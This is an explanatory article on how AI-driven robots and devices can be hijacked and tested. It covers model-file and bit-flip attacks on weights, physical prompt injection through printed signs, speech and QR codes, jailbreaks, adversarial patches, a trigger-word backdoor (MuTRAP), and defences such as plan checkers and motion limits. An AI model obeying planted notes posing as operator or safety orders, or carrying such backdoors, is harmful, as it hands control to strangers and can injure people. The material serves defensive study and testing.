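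These attackers used accelerators because almost every phone has one and apps can reach it; none showed any interest in AI. All the cases involve phones, whose makers have spent years isolating apps from one another. On the Unitree Go2, users' programs already ran with root access, so an attacker would have gained nothing from a driver flaw. Driver flaws become important on a robot once its maker has fixed such basic mistakes and put each service in its own sandbox.

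A robot maker can limit the damage by letting only the services that need the accelerator open its driver, and by using the hardware filter on many chips that restricts which memory the accelerator can access. The driver still needs patches, so the maker should know how long a fix takes to get from the chip maker to robots in use. A tester can measure this.

### Model files that run code

Some file formats for AI models can contain instructions as well as numbers. Python's pickle format, which many researchers have used to save models, is a list of instructions for rebuilding objects, and one of those instructions can be to call a function. A program that loads a malicious pickle file therefore runs the attacker's code with its own privileges. If the robot's AI service has root access, the attacker's code has it too. This is a particular risk when an owner downloads a model from a public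 website.

The remedy is a format such as safetensors, which contains only the weights and a description of their layout. The loader still has to check that the description matches the weights. If a file declares a million weights but contains two million, a loader that skips this check may overflow a buffer, as in UniBLEed. Running the loader in a sandbox without network access is also sensible.

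Attackers have exploited a related weakness in how an AI service reads its input. Between July 2024 and February 2025, somebody uploaded several suspicious image files to VirusTotal, a malware scanning site. Charrier and colleagues found that the files targeted a Samsung service that provides AI features and periodically scans the pictures on a phone. The service read images with a library that had a memory flaw and wasn't isolated from the rest of the service, so one doctored image could give an attacker access to all the photos and videos on the phone. The file names suggest that the images arrived through WhatsApp. The victim would have had to tap an image from a stranger to download it, but the AI service would then open it automatically.

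The image in this attack exploited ordinary software that prepares images for a model, rather than fooling the model itself. A test of an AI camera or robot should therefore include malformed images and sound files as well as misleading ones.

### Genuine firmware, wrong model

An attacker may not need a flaw in the loader if they can give it another model. Makers often keep the model in a separate, writable part of storage so that they can update it without replacing the whole operating system. If secure boot's signature checks don't cover that part, the genuine firmware will load whatever model is stored there.

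The attacker first needs a way to write to the storage, such as temporary root access, a captured device or a flaw in the update service. Someone with root access could also give the robot orders directly, but a swapped model can outlast the break-in, because the robot loads it again after every restart and even after a firmware update that doesn't replace the model. A swapped model is also hard to notice if it behaves like the original in most situations.

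The signature should cover the weights, labels, image preparation and safety thresholds together, along with a version number to block older models, as with firmware. Signing only the weights leaves the other files open to tampering. For example, a security camera may have a genuine model whose fourth output means "person" and whose fifth means "cat". An attacker who swaps those two lines in the label file can make the camera ignore people and raise the alarm for cats. ONEKEY exploited a similar weakness on Jetson boards, where a settings file was unsigned.

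If the device checks the file in storage and then reads it again to load it, an attacker may be able to swap the file between the two reads. The loader should copy the file into protected memory, check that copy and then use it.

### Flipping bits in memory

Even a correctly signed and loaded model can change later. Computer memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and it refreshes the charges before they fade. The cells are arranged in rows, and repeatedly reading one row disturbs the rows beside it. A weak cell there may lose its charge early, which turns a 1 into a 0 or the reverse. An attacker's program can use this effect, called Rowhammer, to change the model while accessing only its own memory, so the operating system's permission checks don't prevent the change.

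To save space, many devices store each weight as an 8-bit whole number and multiply it by a fixed scale. In the usual notation the top bit counts as −128 and the others as 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The number +1 is 00000001. Flipping the top bit gives 10000001, which is

−128 + 1 = −127.

If the scale is 0.02, the weight changes from 0.02 to −2.54. When the neuron's other weights are mostly between −0.2 and 0.2, this one connection has as much influence as a dozen of the others combined. Flipping the lowest bit instead would change the weight by only 0.02.

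A bit flip can do far more damage to a floating-point number, which reserves some bits for an exponent. In the common 16-bit format, flipping the top exponent bit of a weight of 0.02 multiplies it by 2^16, or 65,536, giving about 1,311. A single flip can change the 8-bit weight above by at most 2.56. Storing weights as 8-bit numbers therefore limits how much one flip can change them, although makers do it for speed rather than security.

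A few well-chosen bit flips can ruin a model's accuracy. In simulations from 2019, Rakin, He and Fan reduced an 8-bit image model's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1% by flipping 13 of its 93 million bits. Flipping 100 bits at random lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The danger therefore depends on whether the attacker can choose which bits to flip. This is difficult in real memory because only certain cells are weak enough to flip, so the attacker has to find these cells and then get the right weight stored in one of them.

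GPUHammer, an attack that University of Toronto researchers published in 2025, showed that an attacker can change a model held in a graphics card's memory. The researchers found eight bits they could flip in the memory of an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card. Flipping one bit in the exponent of a 16-bit weight reduced a model's accuracy from about 80% to 0.1%. The attacker's program had to run on the same card as the victim's model, which is common in shared data centres but less common in robots.

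OneFlip, also from 2025, is harder to notice than an attack that makes a model get everything wrong. It flips one bit in a model with 32-bit weights so that the model behaves normally until its input contains a particular pattern, much like a model with a backdoor from training. On average the pattern worked 99.6% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 0.06%, so an accuracy test would almost certainly miss the change. The attacker needs to know the model's weights to choose the bit, so a copy stolen from one robot could help someone alter the model in another.

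Neither attack involved a phone, a robot or a Jetson board, but Rowhammer does work on some phones. In 2016 an attack called Drammer used it to gain root access on several Android models by altering the records that control access to memory, rather than a neural network. This is evidence that mobile memory can be vulnerable, though newer memory chips contain countermeasures of varying quality. It is also a reason to doubt that criminals will soon flip bits in robots' models, because an attacker who can flip a useful bit would usually gain more from root access.

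### Checking the model while it runs

A signature check at loading compares the model file with what the maker signed. If a bit flips in the copy in memory an hour later, the file in storage is unchanged and will pass another check.

Error-correcting memory stores a few extra bits with each group of data. The usual kind can repair one wrong bit in a group and detect two, but it may miss three or more. On the card used in the GPUHammer experiment, it stopped the bit flips but slowed AI calculations by up to 10% and reduced usable memory by 6.25%. It also repairs accidental errors, so it is worth having in a robot anyway. It doesn't protect against an attacker with root access who writes a new weight in the normal way, because the memory calculates new extra bits to match.

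The device can also check the weights in memory at intervals by computing their fingerprint and comparing it with the signed one. Suppose a robot has a 4-gigabyte model and can read 100 gigabytes per second. Each check takes at least 0.04 seconds of the memory's time, so checking every ten seconds uses at least 0.4% of it, plus the computation for the fingerprint. But a robot making 20 decisions per second could make almost 200 with an altered model before a check detects the change. Checking every second reduces this to about 20 decisions but takes ten times as much memory time and computation. The checking program needs to run in a trusted execution environment, since an attacker with root access could otherwise turn it off.

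Encrypting the memory seems like a stronger defence, but encryption alone doesn't prevent bit flips. Xuan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SeDA*, describe the usual method, in which the chip combines the data *P* with a secret stream of bits *K*:

*C* = *P* ⊕ *K*.

The symbol ⊕ gives 0 for two equal bits and 1 for two different bits. To decrypt, the chip combines *C* with *K* again. If the weight is 00000001 and the secret bits are 10110100, the memory contains 10110101. If Rowhammer flips the top bit, the memory contains 00110101, which decrypts to 10000001, or −127 as before. The attacker has made the same change to the weight without being able to read it.

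To detect this, the chip needs an authentication code, a short value calculated from the data and a secret key. The chip stores a code with each block of memory and recalculates it whenever it reads the block. The code also has to include a version number, or an attacker could put back an old block with its old, valid code. An 8-byte code for every 64-byte block adds 12.5% to memory traffic, before counting the version numbers.

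Xuan and colleagues simulated several memory-protection designs on a model of the neural chip in Samsung's Exynos 990 phone processor. Protection in the style of Intel's SGX slowed the chip by 21.1% with 64-byte blocks and 5.8% with 512-byte blocks. MGX, which doesn't need to store version numbers in outside memory, slowed it by 10.95% and 2.9% at the same block sizes. Their own design, SeDA, combines the codes of all the blocks in a layer of the network into one. It had almost no effect on speed and increased memory traffic by 0.03%.

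They also show how such savings can weaken the protection. If a chip uses the same secret bits for every part of a block, an attacker can guess that the most frequent encrypted value stands for zero, the most common number in many networks. The attacker can then work out the secret bits and decrypt the rest of the block. If the chip combines the blocks' codes with ⊕ and those codes don't depend on position, an attacker can shuffle the blocks without changing the combined code, because ⊕ gives the same result in any order. SeDA prevents the first attack by deriving different secret bits for each part of a block, and the second by including each block's position in its code.

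A single code for the whole model would add even less overhead, but the chip could complete the check only after it had finished running the model. A robot's controller would have to hold back the motor command until then, which may be acceptable if a run takes a few hundredths of a second.

SeDA's figures come from simulations, not a finished chip, and only chip makers can use the design, as with masking. Xuan and colleagues also assume that nobody can observe or disturb the inside of the accelerator, so they don't consider the probes and voltage drops that attackers use on captured devices.

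| Defence | Changes it can catch | Changes it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check at loading | A swapped or edited file | Anything after loading | A short delay at each start |
| Error-correcting memory | One or two flipped bits in a group | Some larger errors; deliberate writes with root access | Up to 10% of speed and 6.25% of memory on the GPUHammer card |
| Repeated fingerprint checks | Any change that lasts until the next check | Brief changes; everything if the attacker controls the checker | 0.4% of memory time or more in the example above |
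| Memory encryption alone | None reliably | Bit flips | Extra circuits for encryption |
| Encryption with authentication codes | Changes in memory outside the chip | Faults inside the accelerator; a bad model loaded as if it were genuine | 2.9% to 21.1% of speed in older designs, almost none in SeDA, all simulated |

The smallest devices can't run most of these defenses. Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite a review of AI on microcontrollers, the simple chips in sensors and appliances, which found that masking and even standard network encryption need too much computing power, but that secure boot is still practical. The maker of such a device may be able to do no more than sign the model and have the device restart regularly, which reloads the weights from storage.

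### Weights built into the chip

A more radical answer is to build the weights into the chip's circuits. The start-up Taalas, for example, has built a chip around one language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The main purpose is speed, because the chip doesn't have to fetch the weights from memory. But the design also leaves no model file to swap and no stored charge for Rowhammer to disturb. To change the built-in weights, an attacker has to replace the chip.

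Putting the model's weights in silicon leaves the rest of the path open to attack. The chip still needs a driver, and its inputs and intermediate results still pass through memory that somebody might alter. Software then turns the chip's output into an action, and an attacker with root access can change or ignore that output. A sign that makes the model give a wrong output will still do so.

It will also keep doing so for as long as the chip is in use. If researchers discover a dangerous weakness in an ordinary robot's model, the maker can retrain it and send out an update. With fixed weights, the maker can only filter the inputs and outputs or replace the hardware, as with the BootROM flaw in NVIDIA's Tegra X2. A designer can include a small set of adjustable weights on top of the fixed ones to allow some repairs, but those weights need a signature and protection in memory like any others.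 Fixed weights therefore suit a narrow task that seldom changes, such as recognizing a spoken wake word, better than a household robot whose maker is still discovering what can go wrong.

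## Can a device be steered through what it sees and hears?

A robot's model uses text, sounds and images from its surroundings to decide what to do. A stranger may therefore be able to steer the robot by showing it text or an image on a sheet of paper, even if its firmware, model file and cloud service are all secure.

This also makes the model useful. A robot that fetches medicine has to read labels, and a warehouse robot should take another route when a sign says that an aisle is closed. The planner described earlier computes *p* = G(*u*, *o*), where *u* is the owner's instruction and *o* is what the robot observes. A conventional program keeps these inputs separate, but a language model receives both as one sequence and has only its training to tell them apart.

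Researchers call exploiting this weakness "prompt injection." *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) distinguishes direct injection, which alters the instruction before it reaches the robot, from indirect injection, which puts other text where the robot will read it.

### Signs and leaflets

VicOne trained a robot dog to strike a fighting pose when it saw a picture of a boxer and to make a heart when it saw a picture of a smiling woman. According to iThome, the dog threw a punch after a researcher held a flyer with large bold words about combat in front of the woman's picture. The test used a real robot, but VicOne knew everything about the model because it had trained it. iThome reports no distance, lighting or success rate, and no trial with a harmless flyer. Without such a trial, it is hard to tell whether the words changed the dog's behaviour or the flyer hid part of the picture.

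*Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) asked three models where a robot arm should put a piece of fruit, using overhead photos of a real table with three coloured baskets. Each photo contained a printed note in the same place, and the notes included a harmless one. Writing the note required knowledge of the task but not of the model's internals. The arm never moved, so the study tested only planning from photos.

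Neither the harmless note nor notes that looked like ordinary basket labels ever produced a result an attacker wanted. Notes worded to carry the authority of an operator, a system update or a safety rule succeeded in 57% to 80% of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, depending on how the researchers worded the owner's command. A more explicit command could make an attack easier, since notes with a different sorting rule worked only when the command had stated a rule to replace.

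The models usually explained their choices, which allowed the researchers to split the success rate into two parts:

P(success) ≈ P(model mentions the note) × P(model obeys it, given that it mentions it).

| Model | Mentioned the note | Obeyed it when mentioned | Overall success of the notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 76.7% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.1% | 56.4% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 24.2% | 20.7% | 5.0% |

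When attacks on GPT-4o failed, the model usually didn't mention the note at all, and it explicitly rejected the note in only 11.2% of cases. A larger or better placed note might therefore work much more often. Qwen's resistance seems more robust, because it usually didn't follow even the notes it mentioned.

The study's 5,670 trials are weaker evidence than 5,670 independent trials would be, because the researchers asked each of 567 different questions ten times, with the models set to vary their answers as little as possible. None of the three models is current, so the percentages are also a poor guide to how a robot with a newer model would behave.

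An attacker can also improve a sign by trial and error. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) wrote a program that tries many wordings and colours on a set of images, keeps the ones that work best, then tries similar ones. Their attacker can query the model and knows its standing instructions, but can't see its weights.

In a flight simulator, a drone running GPT-4o had to choose whether to land on a clear roof or one strewn with debris. It always chose the clear roof until the researchers put a sign on the other one. It then chose the roof with debris in 92% of runs, even though height, angle and light varied. The sign's wording and colours both mattered. On a separate set of landing images, signs with good wording in plain black and white succeeded 25.5% of the time, signs with good colours but poor wording 6.3%, and signs with both good wording and good colours 72.75%.

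Burbano and colleagues also tested printed signs on a small real vehicle in a corridor, with another vehicle blocking its path. The tests included good and poor lighting and several positions. Without a sign, GPT-4o wrongly directed the vehicle to drive on in 4% of cases. This rose to 88% with a sign on the obstacle and 92.5% with a sign to the side. The open model InternVL was wrong in 17% of cases without a sign, 54% with a sign on the obstacle and 42% with a sign to the side. One of GPT-4o's answers included a warning that the vehicle might crash but still followed the sign.

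Signs in Chinese and Spanish also fooled the driving model, so bystanders may not understand what a sign is for. But *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI* (2025) points out that a long prompt that works when typed may not fit on a wall.

### Speech

At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, a group called BT6 steered a Unitree Go2 robot dog through only its built-in microphone and camera. Antipov (2026), in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека*, reports that the robot's model treated phrases spoken nearby as part of its situation and could then select more aggressive behaviour. In another demonstration, a QR code made the robot identify a person by their shoes, run up to them and jump.

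The Go2 is sold commercially, but the models were Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 and 2.0, so BT6 probably combined them itself. The attack didn't require stolen passwords or altered firmware. Antipov gives no success rates, distances or lighting conditions, so the demonstration shows that the attack can work but not how often it would in a noisy street.

BT6 also describes cases where the robot ignores, delays or reinterprets later commands because of something it heard earlier. Shouting "stop" may then have no effect, which is another reason to give a robot a stop button that bypasses the model.

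In 2024, a program called RoboPAIR could make robots break their safety rules by searching for persuasive wording. According to Penn Engineering's *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots*, it succeeded against a self-driving model whose code was fully open, a wheeled robot whose code was partly open, and a Go2 robot dog that the researchers could access only through prompts and replies. Attackers therefore didn't need to know the model's internals, although it helped.

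### Patches that look like noise

A sign works because the model can read. An adversarial patch is an image that an attacker has tuned, pixel by pixel, to disturb the model's calculations, and it may contain no words.

Let *o*′ be a camera image with the patch in view, *p* the plan and *a* the correct action. To make the robot fail, the attacker looks for the patch that makes the average error

|Π(*o*′, *p*) − *a*|

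as large as possible over many images. To make it perform a particular action *a*\*, the attacker makes |Π(*o*′, *p*) − *a*\*| as small as possible. With the weights in hand, the attacker can calculate how each pixel affects the error, change all the pixels slightly in the useful direction, and repeat.

*Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports that the early tests used OpenVLA, a public vision-language-action model, to control a seven-jointed arm. Wang, Han and colleagues published the first systematic study in 2024. They had complete knowledge of the model and reduced the success rate on some simulated tasks to zero.

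Later work also covers attackers without full access to the model. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) considers both an attacker with full access and one who can only submit images and instructions and observe the actions the model returns. Its patches look like natural pictures and are meant to trigger an action the attacker chooses. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) studies whether patches made with a model the attacker has also work on one the attacker has never seen. This matters because many robot makers start from the same few public models.

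*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) suggests that some patches work by producing features inside the model much like those of a robot arm, as if a second robot had entered the scene. The model then apparently plans movements from the wrong arm position. The proposed defence compares the camera's view with the robot's readings of its joint positions.

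Researchers disagree about how practical patches are. *When Robots Obey the Patch* describes them as effective when the viewpoint and lighting change. Burbano and colleagues argue that limits on size and perspective make patches less useful against the drones and vehicles they studied. Both may be right, because a patch can fill much of the view from a camera near a robot arm but only a few pixels in the image from a distant drone.

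### Light and false positions

An attacker can also give the sensor a signal that doesn't correspond to anything in the scene. In 2019, Takeshi Sugawara, Kevin Fu and colleagues found that a laser whose brightness varies like a sound wave can move the membrane of a small microphone. They used this to send silent commands to commercial smart speakers up to 110 metres away indoors. The attacker needed a clear line of sight to the microphone but no knowledge of the speech model. Phones and robots use the same type of microphone.

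Satellite positioning has a similar weakness. A receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of radio signals, and a timing error of one microsecond corresponds to a distance error of about 300 metres. Because the signals are faint, a nearby attacker can overpower them with imitations. In 2012, a University of Texas team led by Todd Humphreys used this method outdoors to make a helicopter drone descend from several hundred metres away.

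Sending false positioning signals is the only method in this section with clear evidence of use outside research. iThome mentions that such signals affected more than 800 flights at several Indian airports. A delivery drone may have neither the pilot nor the other instruments that an airliner can fall back on.

### A word that changes the plan

The attacks described so far exploit models that their makers trained honestly. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) instead plants a backdoor during training. The researchers, from Binghamton University in New York, presented it at the robotics conference IROS 2026. The attack targets planners that combine a large shared language model with a soft prompt, a small set of trained numbers that the system places before each instruction. These numbers adapt the model to a particular job, such as kitchen work.

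The attacker supplies the training data for the soft prompt or carries out the training. In simplified form, the training minimizes

L(F(*P*, *x*), *y*) + L(F(*P*, *x* + *t*), *y*ᵇ).

Here F is the shared model, *P* the soft prompt, *x* the task, *y* the right plan, *t* a trigger word and *y*ᵇ the harmful plan. L measures the difference between two plans, and only *P* changes. The first term keeps the robot useful, and the second makes it produce the harmful plan when it receives the trigger.

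The researchers tested seven open models, from GPT-2 Large to models with eight billion parameters, on household tasks. When the instruction contained a trigger, the attack scored between 97.3% and 100%. These scores count harmful steps rather than complete plans, so in the kitchen example, a plan that found and picked up a knife but never cut a hand would score two thirds. Without a trigger, harmful steps were almost absent, and the average success rate on six tasks in a household simulator was slightly higher than before the attack, so a buyer who only checked that the robot does its job would not notice the attack.

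A tester might find the backdoor by trying random words. When the researchers planted ten hand-picked triggers, an unrelated word set off the harmful plan up to 71.6% of the time. Their optimized triggers reduced this to 2.5%. If each random word had an independent 2.5% chance of setting off the plan, trying a hundred words would still have a 92% chance of exposing the backdoor. Assuming independence is optimistic, but the test would take little effort.

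The team also demonstrated the attack on a real arm on a bench, with a toy knife, plastic fruit and a model hand, but without a success rate. Camera distance and light didn't affect the trigger because it was part of the instruction. Patel (2026), in *Hidden Trigger Words Can Make AI-Controlled Robots Misbehave, Researchers Warn*, stresses that the same word would not make an ordinary robot dangerous. The attacker must influence the training and later get the trigger into a command. Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the researchers, considers this practical because many robot companies use models that someone else has trained.

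### Hijacking, or a robot that can't be trusted?

Some of these cases look more like poor reliability than a break-in. A robot that obeys a prankster's sign has not let anyone past a permission check, and it might also obey a film poster. VicOne's chief executive, Cheng Yi-li, describes a household robot that misreads a newspaper advertisement, a case that may involve no attacker. On this view, makers need to train their devices better and apply ordinary safety engineering, and calling the problem hijacking sends it to a security team that can't patch it.

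The opposing argument is that the owner has lost control to someone else, however it happened. BT6 describes cases in which context created by an attacker replaces the operator as the source of commands. A person who can make the robot take a chosen action nine times out of ten has more control than many software exploits provide.

An attack is probably best called hijacking only if the attacker can choose the outcome. By that standard, the sign that draws a drone to a particular roof is hijacking, while a patch that only makes an arm miss the cup is sabotage, though both kinds of attack can injure people. Reliability also matters, and neither the leaflet nor the Black Hat demonstration has a published success rate.

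Steering can also lead to an ordinary takeover. In a talk published by CCC, the German hacker association, researchers used a single spoken or typed sentence to get a Unitree humanoid's language model to run their code with root access. This worked because the model had access to privileged functions. A maker should assume that a stranger can influence the model, and should give the model only the access its task requires.

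### Checking the plan

One defence is to have a second program check the robot's plan before the robot acts on it. Samarakoon and colleagues sent the photo, the command and the proposed plan back to the same model in a fresh conversation. This reduced the notes' success rate from 27.0% to 4.1% with GPT-4o, from 29.4% to 2.9% with Gemini and from 5.0% to zero with Qwen. Many of the notes that still succeeded posed as safety or operator orders, which the checker could also read.

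A warning to ignore text in the scene worked even better with Gemini (0.3%) but less well with GPT-4o (6.7%). Covering all text in the photo stopped every attack, but it would also stop a robot from reading a medicine label. The researchers didn't test signs designed to defeat these defences.

PROTEA, the Binghamton team's own defence, checks for harm spread across several steps. For example, a robot might put someone's medicine in a cardboard box and later throw the box away, with each step looking harmless alone. The procedure in *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) works roughly as follows.

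1. It removes objects that the plan doesn't involve from the description of the room.
2. A language model judges whether the next action is malicious, given the current state of the room and the earlier actions.
3. If the action seems safe, the model predicts how it will change the room and stores the result.
4. The procedure continues until it reaches the end of the plan or finds a harmful action, in which case the robot stops.

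The researchers tested PROTEA on simulated household plans, some with harmful steps inserted, and compared it with a simple check that gives the judge model the whole plan at once. With three of the six judge models, PROTEA raised more false alarms than the simple check without catching noticeably more attacks.

| Judge model | Harmful plans missed, simple check | Harmful plans missed, PROTEA | False share of alarms, simple check | False share of alarms, PROTEA |
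|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.0% | 7.6% | 9.8% | 19.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 14.5% | 14.4% | 3.7% | 24.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 4.5% | 5.4% | 7.1% | 31.1% |

Seeing one action at a time led these models to flag harmless steps, such as walking towards a bin, as suspicious. PROTEA helped the other three judges more. Under the simple check, Llama 3.3 missed 21% of harmful plans, Mixtral 47% and Phi-4 49%. They caught substantially more with PROTEA.

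Even a good checker could be annoying at home, where almost every plan is harmless. Suppose it misses 5% of harmful plans and wrongly stops 7% of harmless ones. Grok-3-mini had about these error rates with the simple check, assuming half the test plans were harmful. A robot with 20 harmless plans a day would stop needlessly 1.4 times a day on average. If one plan in 10,000 were harmful, only about one stop in 740 would be for a harmful plan, and many owners would turn the checker off.

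PROTEA also assumes that the judge is trustworthy and has an accurate description of the room. If a patch or a false sensor signal has corrupted that description, the judge may approve a plan that is unsafe in the real room.

### Limits outside the model

Limits on force and speed work regardless of what caused the bad command. A separate controller checks each movement and blocks any that exceeds a fixed limit. A moving robot's kinetic energy is ½*mv*², so slowing a 15-kilogram robot dog from 3 metres per second to 0.5 reduces its energy from 67.5 joules to about 1.9. The dog may still knock over a toddler, but it will do much less damage.

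The model must not be able to switch these limits off. BT6 found a command in the Go2's firmware that disables obstacle avoidance, and concluded that some combinations of assigned roles could disable object detection. Motion limits also don't prevent harm done with slow, gentle movements, such as pouring detergent into a coffee machine. Stopping isn't always safe either; a drone, for example, has to land somewhere. An attacker may also want the robot to stop. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) cites attacks that keep a robot idle with plausible but false warnings.

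Authenticating commands helps when a stranger tries to give the robot instructions by voice or QR code. The robot could require confirmation from the owner's phone before it runs, jumps or picks up a knife. *AuthGuard-R* argues for assuming that the planner and everything it reads may be hostile, so this check belongs outside the model. But authentication can't stop the surroundings from influencing how a robot carries out a genuine order. It also doesn't stop MuTRAP if someone persuades the owner to say the trigger word.

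Comparing sensors is most useful against false signals. A device can compare its microphones, because a laser usually hits only one while a voice reaches them all. A drone can compare its satellite position with its cameras and motion sensors, though an attacker may respond by shifting the false position slowly enough to look like normal drift. Europe's Galileo satellites now sign their navigation messages, so a suitable receiver can reject forged ones, but an attacker can still rebroadcast genuine signals with a delay. Comparing sensors doesn't protect against a printed sign, because the sign is really there and every sensor will agree on it.

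## How is a device tested for hijacking?

A maker can find out how well a robot resists all these attacks only by having somebody try them. The example here is an invented home robot that picks up toys and fetches things. It weighs 12 kilograms and has wheels, an arm, a camera and a microphone. The owner sets it up over Bluetooth, then gives it orders by voice or through a phone app that connects to it through the maker's cloud. A vision-language-action model runs on a board inside the robot. The maker expects to sell 20,000 of these robots and has given a testing company six weeks, four robots and permission to ruin two of them.

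### What the testers write down first

The testers first list the assets, which are the things an attacker might want to control or steal. For this robot, the assets are the arm and wheels, the camera and microphone, the map of the home, the Wi-Fi password, the model, and any key that works on more than one robot. For each asset, the testers write a rule that must always hold, such as "only the owner's account can open the camera". Even rules this obvious are worth writing down, because Unitree's cloud broke one by decrypting any robot's key for any account.

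The testers then choose the attackers: a guest on the home Wi-Fi, a neighbour within Bluetooth range, a customer with another robot of the same model, a thief, and a visitor with a printed sign. They limit each attacker's time and equipment, because a claim like "The robot resists other customers" is too vague to disprove. A testable version is "A customer with one robot and ten working days can't move anybody else's robot."

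Oesch and colleagues propose three questions for any device. What can an attacker obtain from a single unit? What could the attacker then do to other units? How can the maker detect unauthorized changes and recover from them? Testers easily forget the last question because it concerns the maker's staff more than the robot. They could report one robot as stolen and time how long the staff take to cancel its credentials without disconnecting anyone else's.

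Threat catalogues help testers avoid overlooking known types of attack. MITRE, a US non-profit, publishes two that suit this robot. EMB3D, for embedded devices, lists the threats and protections that go with each device property, such as having a debug port or accepting over-the-air updates. It deals mainly with hardware, software and networks, so testers also need ATLAS, which covers attacks on AI systems, such as poisoned training data and prompt injection, and groups them by the attacker's goal. The Robot Security Framework, from the Spanish company Alias Robotics, divides the work into physical, network, firmware and application layers. Testers who use these lists still have to check whether this particular maker's server verifies who owns a robot.

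### Interfaces and firmware

To list the interfaces, the testers open the case, identify every radio and connector, and record which servers the robot contacts. They repeat this during set-up, normal use, charging and an update, because some services run only part of the time. This step finds things the maker forgot. A robotic lawnmower that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues examined had its own mobile data connection, so blocking it on the home network would not have taken it offline. The testers can miss a service that starts only after a particular message. The robot passes if the maker's list includes every open interface and gives a reason for each.

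Next, the testers copy the firmware from two robots and compare the copies. Any secret found in both may work on the whole fleet, as Unitree's Bluetooth keys did. The testers also look for outdated components and leftover debugging tools. If the firmware is encrypted, the maker should give them a readable copy so that they don't waste their six weeks trying to get past encryption that an attacker may have a year to break.

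To pass, the two robots must share no secrets and contain no component with a flaw that attackers are known to use. But reading the firmware does not reveal mistakes on the server.

### Two accounts and two robots

One of the cheapest tests would have caught the largest takeovers described earlier. Suppose Anna's account owns robot 1 and Ben's owns robot 2. The testers record every request Anna's app makes, then repeat each one with one thing changed.

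| Sender | Request | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's account | Open robot 1's camera | Allow |
| Anna's account | Open robot 2's camera | Refuse |
| Robot 1's certificate | Read messages meant for robot 2 | Refuse |
| Ben's account, after he has sold robot 2 to Anna | Open robot 2's camera | Refuse |
| A phone within Bluetooth range, without an account | Change robot 1's Wi-Fi network | Refuse unless somebody presses the button on the robot |

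This test would have exposed the flaws in DJI's and Shark's servers and the one in Unitree's cloud. A single wrong answer counts as a failure. An app may make 150 kinds of request, and the server may accept others that the app never makes, so the testers need the maker's full list of requests and a program that tries each one.

One attempt per request is usually enough, because a server that checks ownership normally does so every time. However, while testing a window-cleaning robot, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues once received the product description of another company's air conditioner from the cloud platform that both products used. They couldn't reproduce the error, and they suspect that it depends on how busy the platform is. Testers should therefore repeat the most important requests while the server is under load.

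### Malformed data

A parser is code that reads incoming data and works out its structure. The robot has parsers for Bluetooth messages, images, sound, update packages and model files, and a mistake in any of them may let an attacker run code. Testers look for these mistakes by fuzzing, which means feeding a parser huge numbers of malformed inputs and watching for crashes.

Parsers usually reject purely random data early. If a parser ignores every message that doesn't start with a particular four-byte marker, a random message has about one chance in 4.3 billion of passing that check. Modern fuzzers therefore start from valid messages, alter them slightly, and keep the versions that reach new parts of the code. This works well for finding memory errors such as the buffer overflow in the G1's set-up software. A reasonable pass mark is a week of fuzzing per parser without an unexplained crash,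 reported along with how much of the code the fuzzer reached.

Fuzzing is much worse at finding logic bugs, where the software breaks one of its own rules without crashing. Drescher (2026) points out in *How To Fuzz for Logic Bugs?* that these bugs don't come from unsafe use of memory. The fuzzer therefore needs another signal that something has gone wrong, which testers call an oracle. The rules from the start of the test can supply one. For example, the fuzzer could raise an alarm whenever Ben's robot moves in response to a message from Anna's account.

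A long record of clean tests doesn't rule out memory errors either. Anthropic reports that its AI model Claude Opus 4.6 found serious flaws, some of them decades old, in software that fuzzers had tested for years. A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, but only for the properties that somebody thought to state. Such proofs are becoming practical. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

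### Updates and start-up

The testers now try to install files that the robot should reject: an update with one altered byte, an update signed with their own key, a genuine but old version, and the genuine model with an edited label file. They cut the power halfway through an update. Then they alter each stored stage of the start-up sequence in turn, including the settings files. To pass, the robot must reject every altered file and still be able to start from its last good version.

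Testers should buy at least one of the robots from a shop, because the maker may have turned on secure boot only in the units it sent them. The tests can miss a flaw in correctly signed code, such as the one in NVIDIA's disk-unlocking script. They can also miss a file that an attacker swaps after the check but before the robot uses it.

### How much a clean record proves

In the fault injection test, the testers load altered firmware and disturb the chip's voltage while it checks the signature. They count how often the chip runs the firmware anyway. If it never does, they still have to work out how small the success rate must be.

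If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean trials, the success rate could still be 1%.

Fault injection needs far more trials than that. At two seconds per attempt, 100,000 attempts take a little over two days, and if all of them fail, the upper bound on the success rate falls to 0.003%. At that rate, an attacker would have an even chance of breaking in after about 23,000 attempts, or less than 13 hours, so two days of failed attempts in the laboratory don't rule out an attack that succeeds overnight.

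The calculation also assumes that the testers disturbed the chip as effectively as an attacker would. If they never found the right moment to disturb it, their 100,000 failed attempts don't show that a better-timed attack would fail. A useful report lists the moments and methods they tried, and a pass applies only to those.

### Comparing two sets of traces

The leakage test looks for signs that the chip's power use or emissions depend on the data it processes. The testers record the chip thousands of times while the model processes one fixed image, and thousands of times while it processes random images, mixing the two in random order. At each moment of the recording, they compare the averages *m*₁ and *m*₂ of the two sets with a t-test:

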